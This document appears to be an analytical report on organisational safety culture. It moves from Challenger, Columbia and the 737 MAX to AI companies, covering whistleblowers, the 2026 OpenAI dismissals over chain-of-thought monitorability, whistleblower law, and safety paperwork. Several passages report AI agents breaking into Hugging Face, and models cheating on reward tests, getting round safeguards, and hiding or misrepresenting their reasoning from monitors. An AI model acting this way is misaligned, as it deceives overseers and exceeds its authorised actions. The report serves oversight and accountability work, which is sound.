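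Thiokol first recommended in writing that NASA should not launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C). NASA's booster managers disputed this, and Thiokol's management reversed its position while its engineers continued to object. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the people who made the final decision did not know about the written recommendation or the engineers' opposition, and that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The Commission noted with surprise that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

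A launch review normally requires engineers to show that a rocket is safe to fly, but on the night before Challenger's launch they had to show that it was not. No shuttle had launched in such cold, and the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The booster project's chief engineer described a similar burden of proof in earlier decisions. He told the sociologist Diane Vaughan that to get money and time for a redesign, people had to "show you've got a technical issue that is unsafe to fly". The less data there is, the more the burden of proof matters, because a lack of evidence that would normally delay a launch lets it go ahead when engineers have to prove danger.

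### Did the managers knowingly break the rules?

The Presidential Commission said that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, says the Commission concluded that the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan reads the Commission and the press as blaming people for breaking rules and hiding information to keep to a schedule.

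Vaughan started out with the same view. About a year into her research, she examined three supposed rule violations and found that each had followed NASA's procedures. A waiver was a signed record that an item had gone through an extra review. The words "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared on the charts for parts all over the shuttle because the procedures required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable. The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves written the earlier analyses that accepted the damage. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, the Commission called to testify only the seven who had opposed launching. Vaughan concluded that the disaster was a mistake made by people who conformed.

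How to prevent a recurrence depends on whether managers broke the rules or followed them. If they broke them, an organisation can punish them and enforce the rules more strictly. If they followed them, their replacements will probably do the same until somebody changes the rules.

Allinson thinks the word "mistake" excuses the people responsible. He points out that Vaughan's own book describes top officials who deliberately weakened the internal safety system and cut testing. NASA had picked the booster design that ranked last of four on engineering, and nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings. In his view, managers who see lives at risk have to do more than follow reporting rules. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most strongly to the launch, was angry when he read Vaughan's draft and told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

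Vaughan is more convincing than Allinson about what the middle managers believed, because she read the documents in chronological order and learned what the terms meant inside NASA. The managers accepted her account, but they had an obvious interest in calling the decision a mistake. Allinson's criticism applies mainly to the people above them. Senior officials can knowingly weaken a safety system, and their staff can then follow the weakened procedures in good faith.

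### Columbia and the 737 MAX

In February 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had broken off its fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. Foam had hit shuttles before, and NASA had gradually come to regard the strikes as normal, as it had with O-ring damage. The NASA history *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes a culture of pressure to produce, businesslike efficiency, deference to hierarchy and rule-following that persisted between the accidents.

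A few bad managers can't easily explain why the same pattern recurred after 17 years and many changes of staff. But this recurrence is weaker support for Vaughan's explanation than it seems, because she largely wrote the chapter of the official Columbia report that dealt with these causes.

The Federal Aviation Administration let some Boeing employees check parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf. They owed the regulator an independent judgement, but worked for a firm that wanted its new 737 MAX certified quickly. The aircraft had a flight-control system that could push its nose down. Kroll and colleagues say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities around this system. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system had worked well in a military tanker, the KC-46. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots.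 Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

NASA and Boeing both relied on past success that no longer applied, NASA's from a warmer launch and Boeing's from a different aircraft. But the 737 MAX looks less like an honest mistake, because Boeing kept relevant information from pilots. Encouraging engineers to speak up would not have been enough at Boeing, because the people who checked the design for the regulator depended on the company for their pay and promotion. Employees who test their own company's AI model before release are in a similar position.

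### Just culture and high-reliability organisations

Safety specialists often recommend a "just culture", in which an organisation does not punish honest mistakes but does hold people responsible for reckless behaviour. Staff then have less reason to hide errors, and the organisation can still act against someone who ignores a known danger. Telling the two apart is difficult, and after a disaster an ordinary decision can easily look reckless, as Vaughan thought had happened with NASA's waivers. Aviation and medicine therefore have schemes that formally protect staff who report problems, so that they do not have to rely on a manager's goodwill.

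A just culture mainly helps people who are afraid to speak. It would have done little for Thiokol's engineers, who spoke clearly and lost.

High-reliability organisations do hazardous work with few serious accidents. According to Kroll and colleagues, they treat small irregularities as information about the whole system, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. They value maintenance, have people check each other's work, and make clear who decides. These habits can give way under pressure. Kroll and colleagues report that only one submarine covered by SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme to protect submarine hulls, has been lost in an accident. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of that submarine, the USS Scorpion, to get it back to sea sooner.

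Experiments have found that appointing a devil's advocate has limited effects when the dissent is not genuine or colleagues regard it as an exercise. Kroll and colleagues think it matters more whether an organisation has agreed beforehand which concerns will settle a decision, so that people do not have to win the same argument each time.

Large internet companies do this with an "error budget". If a service promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the engineers can hold back new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but the companies deliberately make this difficult and require a written review. A safety programme could set its limit on warning signs, since it cannot budget for catastrophes in the same way. If NASA had had a rule that any O-ring erosion stopped flights until the joint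 was fixed, the engineers would not have had to prove their case during the teleconference.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good organisation could prevent every disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that in some systems, small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee and spread too fast for anyone to step in. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. An extra safeguard may catch one fault, but it also adds parts that can interact with the rest. Perrow proposed redesigning or abandoning the most dangerous of these systems.

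This does not describe Challenger very well. Engineers had foreseen the danger and asked to delay the launch. Allinson notes that Perrow did not consider Challenger a normal accident, although others who used his theory did.

Both sides of this debate are hard to prove wrong, because after any disaster a believer in high reliability can say that the organisation had become careless, and a follower of Perrow can say that an accident was bound to happen. Perrow's objection is still useful before an accident, because it leads managers to consider first whether they can simplify the system, slow it down or make it easier to stop, and only then to ask people to be more careful.

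### What carries over to AI

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that a high AUC, a common score for how well a model separates one category from another, does not make an AI system safe, because safety depends on how the model, its users and the organisation around it interact. In their view, developers keep improving or testing the model when they should also look at who can stop a release and what managers reward. They list six lessons that earlier industries learned through hard experience and that AI developers have yet to learn.

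| Problem | Earlier cases | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating risk | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark results as proof of safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Targets reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, USS Scorpion | Companies race each other and launch unfinished products |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Companies pass findings about harm to lawyers and press officers |
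| Safe parts, unsafe system | Chernobyl | Companies rely on filters and guard models to keep a whole system safe |
| Shifting responsibility | Uber's self-driving car, Air France 447 | The "human in the loop" takes the blame |

Blaming people for the failures of systems they oversee can also keep them quiet. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise her. A reviewer who expects to be blamed for whatever an AI agent does has a good reason not to mention a near miss.

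Kroll and colleagues base their argument on examples of organisations that had failed. Many companies are rushed and dislike bad news without causing a disaster, so we cannot estimate from these examples how much such habits raise the risk. Kroll and colleagues also decline to discuss existential risk from future AI, which they regard as a distraction from systems already in use. Readers who disagree can still accept the lessons, since a warning about a more capable model can get lost in the same ways.

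### Where the comparison is weak

Engineers could see that an O-ring had eroded and knew it was not supposed to. AI developers have few standards that clear. DeepMind admitted that some of the thresholds in its tests for scheming were somewhat arbitrary. A company that raises a threshold after a model has crossed it may have learned that the old one was too strict, or may be getting used to a danger, and outsiders can hardly tell which. It helps to write down, before the test, what would count as failure and what evidence would justify changing the standard.

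AI developers also release new models within months, whereas NASA accepted damage to the same joint for nearly a decade. Each new model is an opportunity to reassess the risks, but teams under time pressure are likely to start from their last decision, and frequent releases give them more chances to extend what it allows. DeepMind assumes that the models it develops between regular tests will stay below its Critical Capability Levels. This is reasonable as long as progress is gradual, but like NASA's reasoning, it relies on earlier results when conditions may have changed.

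Aviation has investigated crashes and near misses for decades, and AI has no comparable record. Someone who warns of a kind of failure that has never happened is therefore in the same position as Thiokol's engineers, who had no data from such a cold launch. This makes it more important for AI companies to decide in advance who has to prove what. They can gather far more data than NASA had from 24 launches, because they can run a model thousands of times in a test environment, but the results apply only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

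Leading AI researchers can also change jobs more easily than the engineers Vaughan describes, who identified closely with their employer because their specialised skills made it hard to leave. Kroll and colleagues say that some researchers do move because they think a company is, or is not, serious about safety. The threat of leaving gives researchers some power to make managers listen, but when one does leave, the old team has one fewer person likely to object to the next release.

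## What happens to staff of AI companies who raise safety concerns?

Most of the evidence about how AI companies treat employees who warn of a danger comes from former employees, open letters and journalists with unnamed sources. This is because managers at these companies have seldom had to explain that treatment in public, whereas NASA's managers had to explain the Challenger launch to a public commission. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI.

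### Criticism and exit agreements in 2024

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company in May 2024 and wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that they did not yet know when the company's more capable models would meet its safety standards, and that they would accept release delays if necessary.

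Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Leike had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time before he quit. Like Thiokol's engineers, he had spoken up but lost the argument.

Other people had a financial reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI had asked staff to sign non-disparagement agreements tied to their shares. A critic could lose a great deal of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit a month before Leike, said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company. After protests, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements. Nobody can tell how many people had kept silent because of the agreements, since anyone who complied left no trace.

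In June 2024, thirteen people signed an open letter called "Right to Warn". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind, as VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reports. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money people have already earned
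- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism by current and former staff
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed, gave the company credit for dropping the non-disparagement terms. But he warned in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* that staff might still fear that OpenAI would fire them and sue them for damages. Platformer's column *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for calling the company reckless without giving many details. The criticism is fair but hard to weigh, because the confidentiality agreements they were objecting to would have kept them from giving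 details.

OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. It was unclear at the time what they were supposed to have leaked (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. Kokotajlo described milder pressure. He told Fortune that people who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI had felt a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish (The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*).

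### The dismissals of October 2026

In the best-documented case, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the autumn of 2026. A Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of the events before the dismissals.

The three were campaigning about monitorability, the ability to oversee a model by reading its reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People and monitoring programs can read these steps and sometimes catch a model planning something it should not do. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni co-led a paper that urged developers to preserve monitorability. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

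In the summer of 2026, employees at several companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt, and gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

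Korbak, meanwhile, was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. METR was investigating how, in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help it read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

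On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the article confused. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak, and its security staff questioned several employees. They asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, dates the dismissals themselves to that day.

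#### The researchers' account

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being the source for The Information's article and wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They said they had communicated with outside groups in discussion with board members and top executives (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Each also said that OpenAI had given a different reason for dismissing them.

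| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed sensitive details first |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had old access from recruiting work, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

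Wang said she had asked the IT department to remove her access nearly a year earlier. Korbak said nobody gave him a written reason or told him what he had said wrongly, or when. He had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believed this was why he lost his job, according to his post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni thought the company had punished them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

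The letter asked for fairly little. The researchers wanted OpenAI to preserve monitorability, to let its safety staff keep talking to colleagues elsewhere, and to keep its public commitment to place outside safety auditors inside the company. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

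#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said from the start that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. In a memo to staff on 7 October, an unnamed research leader said that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a longer statement that OpenAI published two days later, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that staff debate safety every day, often in highly critical terms, and that the company is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They also said that they had championed the three researchers' voices and were deeply sad about the outcome. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends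 firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement.

The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. In Wang's case, she said, the company had no problem with the access itself.

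OpenAI had reasons to be careful with its secrets. Another company could copy a new model design, and weeks earlier police had arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. If an employee discusses work with an outsider through disappearing messages on a private phone, it is very hard for an investigator to rule out a leak.

#### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It generally keeps employment matters private, which would explain its silence towards the press but not why the researchers got nothing in writing, if their account is right. A company that expects a lawsuit, though, may prefer to write down as little as possible.

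Records could settle some of the disputed facts. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, and she admits to opening one sensitive message, so the mail system's logs should show who is right. OpenAI told Fortune that it did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR, whereas Korbak says this was the only reason anyone gave him (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The dispute over the Signal chats is harder to settle because, if the messages are gone, neither side can use them to show whether the researchers leaked anything.

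Both explanations could be true, since the three may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. Korbak says that disappearing messages are ordinary security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If so, it matters how OpenAI treated other employees who used them, including the others its security staff questioned in September.

Balesni was unsure about the motive. He later wrote that part of him hoped it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" after a difficult summer (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). The published evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI dismissed the researchers for their views. It is clearer that the company handled the matter badly if it wanted other employees to keep talking to auditors, because those employees still don't know what they would have to avoid.

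#### What has happened since

OpenAI has not used the dismissals as a reason to end outside evaluation, which the researchers had feared it would. Later in October it said it had run a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Anthropic also announced a deal to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. Anthropic's employees may share information with them except in some categories, including the design of its models. Anthropic cited the risk of leaks. That concern is understandable, but whether people can monitor a model depends partly on its design, so auditors may lack the information they most need to judge this.

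Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI had dismissed them for it. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns, and requested answers to their 11 sets of questions by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

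The dismissals can make staff more cautious whichever account of them is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, and Wang worries that employees will not dare tell auditors what is going on. Both are in a dispute with the company, but what they describe is plausible, because an employee who cannot tell what the offence was may decide that saying nothing is the only safe choice. This caution would weaken two of the five conditions of real review, first protection and soon after evidence, since auditors depend on staff to tell them where to look.

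*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that the case proves voluntary oversight fails. Brockman had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days later, news broke that OpenAI had reportedly dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. Koch, Turner and Scorah, who help AI whistleblowers, think that a company under such a regime will share what it likes and hide the rest. The dismissals contradict the accord less clearly than they suggest, because a company can promise auditors access through a contract and still forbid staff to share more privately. But their conclusion does not depend on this case, since the company does decide what its auditors see under a voluntary accord.

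### Complaints about culture and disagreements about strategy

Some people who publicly resign over safety say that managers ignored or punished them. Others were free to raise concerns but think the company, or the whole industry, is doing the wrong thing.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 seems to be of the second kind. He told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him. He left days after it came out, warning publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. That is an objection to building such systems at the current pace, and a company could lose someone who holds it even if it let its staff speak with complete freedom. Kokotajlo similarly quit OpenAI because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

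The difference affects which remedies help. A just culture, better reporting channels and protection from reprisals do little for someone who has been heard and overruled. That person can only persuade the leadership, accept its decision or leave. Leike's case has elements of both, since he disagreed with OpenAI's priorities and also said that his team lacked the resources to do its work.

Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that another former OpenAI safety employee considers the company's safety culture inherently broken and proposes that Silicon Valley bring in safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation. They would help to ensure that "no single machine failure or human error would result in tragedy". This is the principle of redundancy. If a plant has two independent safety systems that each fail once in a hundred emergencies, both should fail together only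 once in ten thousand. Software companies, by contrast, are used to releasing a product, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, which works well when the first failure does little harm.

Nuclear and aviation experts could help AI companies most with how they are organised, such as who can halt a test and who checks whom. They could help less with the models, because engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks, but a capable model may look for a way round each safeguard in turn, so the second may fail for the same reason as the first. The calculation above would then be much too optimistic. Charles Perrow's warning that extra safeguards add new interactions also applies.

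### When staff have been heard

The strongest evidence that employees can raise safety concerns is that many have done so. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, staff of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Wang, who coined the term "pacing", counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier laboratories. The signatories evidently did not expect that putting their names to the letter would end their careers.

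Some OpenAI staff also spoke bluntly under their own names. While he worked there, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Korbak said that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI tolerated such remarks and gave Korbak the sensitive job of dealing with METR despite his open criticism. This suggests that the freedom to speak was real, although a critic may take the fact that both men later lost their jobs as proof that it was an illusion.

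Companies have also changed course after staff pressure. The clearest case is OpenAI's release of former employees from their exit agreements, because the pressure was about those terms. In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea of pacing. Altman also promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, and OpenAI has since paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It is harder to tell how much staff pressure contributed to these changes, because the same weeks brought the disclosure of further incidents, questions from Congress and bad publicity, any of which might have been enough. The pause is a more substantial change than the endorsements, because it delays products and costs money.

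Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter to Altman, which cites The New York Times. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Greg Casar, who led the group of House Democrats, did not mention these warnings.

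If the report is accurate, the two employees gave the right people a specific and correct warning, but it changed nothing in time. As far as anyone has said, they were not punished. Hindsight may make their warning seem to stand out more than it did, since executives at a large developer probably hear many warnings and reporters will look for the one that came true. But an executive can check within a day whether anyone is watching a test, which is not possible with a prediction of some distant danger.

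### What unnamed employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, is the broadest report so far on what people inside the two companies think. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the newest internal models, which are far more powerful than the public ones. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

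The sources gave two technical reasons. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to get the reward, sometimes by getting round safeguards. The most advanced models have also hidden or misrepresented their reasoning to satisfy whoever is monitoring them. The sources were describing the loss of monitorability that Korbak and Balesni had warned of. Several employees added that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and feared that they would put profit first.

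Neither company disputed that the problem exists. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article contains no reply from executives to the specific charge that they would put profit before safety.

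Mills's two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, and enough to show that the worry is more than one person's grievance. But even if all of them were employees, they would be only about one in 600 or 700, assuming Wang's guess about the size of the workforce is roughly right. Mills also spoke to people outside the companies, and those who contact a reporter are likely to be more alarmed than their colleagues. Her article is therefore good evidence that some insiders hold these fears and that the companies are debating them, but weak evidence that most employees agree.

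The sources who described particular problems at their own companies stayed anonymous, whereas more than a thousand people signed their names in July to a general request for a slower pace. The sources may have been afraid after the October dismissals. Ordinary confidentiality rules may also explain their anonymity, because describing an unreleased model to a journalist would be a serious breach at almost any technology company.

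### What the law protects

"Right to Warn" pointed out that most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many dangers of AI involve nothing illegal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids developers of the largest models from retaliating against certain employees for reporting certain dangers, or from using contracts to prevent such reports.

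The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer on a product team who notices a danger may not qualify. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. That means, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee can report the concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who made the report every month what they have done about it.

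Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect workers, including contractors, who report a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It would also make agreements to waive these rights unenforceable.

The European Union's AI Act extends the general 2019 directive on whistleblowers to breaches of the Act itself from August 2026. The directive protects a wide range of workers, but only for reports about breaches of the law. Workers may report inside the company or to an authority. They may go public only under certain conditions, for example if a report to the authorities led to no suitable action or if the danger is imminent.

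| Law | Concerns it covers | Who may receive the report | Does an outside evaluator count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, breaches of the act | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, colleagues who can investigate | No |
| Federal bill, as introduced | Security weaknesses, substantial dangers, breaches of federal law | Federal authorities, Congress, superiors, colleagues who can investigate | Probably not |
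| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer's reporting channel, public authorities, the public in some cases | Only if the employer uses it as a reporting channel |

An employee who gives confidential material to an organisation like METR without permission is therefore largely unprotected, even if METR is best able to understand it. The "Right to Warn" signatories had asked for a channel to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, but lawmakers left it out. They had a reason, because a government office has legal duties of secrecy, whereas anyone can found a nonprofit and call it an evaluator, and its staff may later join a competitor. A legislature could address this by accrediting evaluators. A company can act sooner by stating in its contract with an evaluator what employees may tell the evaluator, and promising not to punish employees who share that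 information.

The law gives more protection to what the three researchers said inside OpenAI. Korbak told colleagues for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents, and SB 53 covers warnings to superiors. A court would have to decide whether such a loss is a specific and substantial danger or a general worry about where the technology is heading. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. To meet that demanding standard in a case like this one, the company would have to describe the misconduct in detail.

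None of these laws gives general protection to an employee of a private American company who talks to the press, as the sources for the Axios story did. Anthropic's employees gained another way to report concerns when the company went public in autumn 2026. American securities law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so an employee who believed Anthropic had misled investors about safety could report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

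### Whose cases become public

Nearly all the people named here left or lost their jobs. Newspapers don't write about a concern when a manager fixes the problem within days, so public cases make companies look worse at listening than they are. Public cases also leave out employees who were too frightened to say anything, which makes companies look better than they are.

The number of public cases is a poor way to compare companies. Suppose that staff at each of two companies raise 100 concerns in a year. The first company acts on 90, and 5 of the 10 people it ignored resign in public protest. The second acts on only 20, but its staff have a lot of shares to lose, and only 4 of the 80 people it ignored go public. The first company would look slightly worse by this count. OpenAI's prominence among public cases could mean that it treats critics worse than its competitors do, that its staff are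 more willing to complain, or that more journalists cover it.

In a survey that Movchan Agency published in October 2026, 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent said they feared that the industry would blacklist them and 40 per cent that they would lose equity, according to Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*.

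These reasons match what former OpenAI employees have described, but the 82 per cent figure should be interpreted cautiously. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count alongside someone who hid a dangerous test result. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the safety staff of a few frontier laboratories, and a single figure for all of them cannot show whether people at Anthropic, say, find it easier to speak up than people at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Comparing the companies would require a survey that asks the same questions at each one, run by someone the staff trust to keep their answers confidential. Nobody seems to have published one.

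Even that survey would miss people who have already left. If 30 of a company's 100 safety staff distrust its managers and half of those 30 leave, the share who distrust them falls from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent (15 of 85). This would look like a considerable improvement, even though the managers had changed nothing.

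## How do safety processes turn into paperwork?

A written procedure can make up for some of the silence described above. If every release needs a risk assessment, somebody has to ask about the danger each time, even if nobody feels brave enough to raise it. But people can complete the assessment without learning anything from it, and managers can treat the completed form as proof that the danger is under control.

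### From a danger to a completed form

Suppose an AI company introduces a risk assessment after a bad release, and the head of safety wants to know whether it works. The company makes 40 releases a year. Without the assessment, one release in 200 would cause a serious incident, and a good assessment halves that rate. After five years, the chance of having had no serious incident is 61 per cent if the assessment is good and 37 per cent if it has no effect. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the assessment works, but she can count the completed forms in an afternoon.

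Managers receive a report on the share of releases with a completed safety assessment form, and they set a target for it. An engineer who spends two weeks on an assessment and finds something awkward misses the launch date, while a colleague who adapts last quarter's text meets it. Before long, nearly every form contains the same conclusion and executives stop reading them. The engineers notice and put in less effort. The company ends up with a complete set of assessments that no longer affect its decisions, although nobody lied or wanted a dangerous release.

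### Why organisations keep procedures that do little

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal procedures and what it does. The idea comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977). *Institutionalized Organizations* argued that organisations adopt many offices, programmes and procedures because society regards them as proper. These bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work.

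General rules often fit particular cases badly. Close inspection would expose this, so organisations inspect less, keep their goals vague and let staff work out informally how to do the job. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies accept credentials at face value, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting competently and in good faith. Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraudulent, and thought it might be the best way to get people to try hard. They took no position on whether organisations that separate their formal rules from their actual work do worse overall.

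They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find the output hard to judge, and gave research and development units as an example. An AI safety team's output is also hard to judge, because it is largely the absence of a disaster. But the paper is theoretical, so it explains why a gap would arise without measuring how large or harmful such gaps are.

More auditing does not necessarily close the gap. Power (1999) argues in *The Audit Society* that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine, often with harmful side effects. According to LSE, the London university where Power is a professor of accounting, he found that organisations introduced numerical performance measures to make themselves auditable. An auditor can easily check that a risk assessment exists and is signed, but not whether its author thought hard, so an organisation that wants to pass will get better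 at producing signed assessments.

Kroll and colleagues draw on Power when they warn that people can come to perform risk management as an end in itself. They count much of the auditing and documentation of AI models among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". An unvalidated practice has not been shown to reduce harm, but it may still do so.

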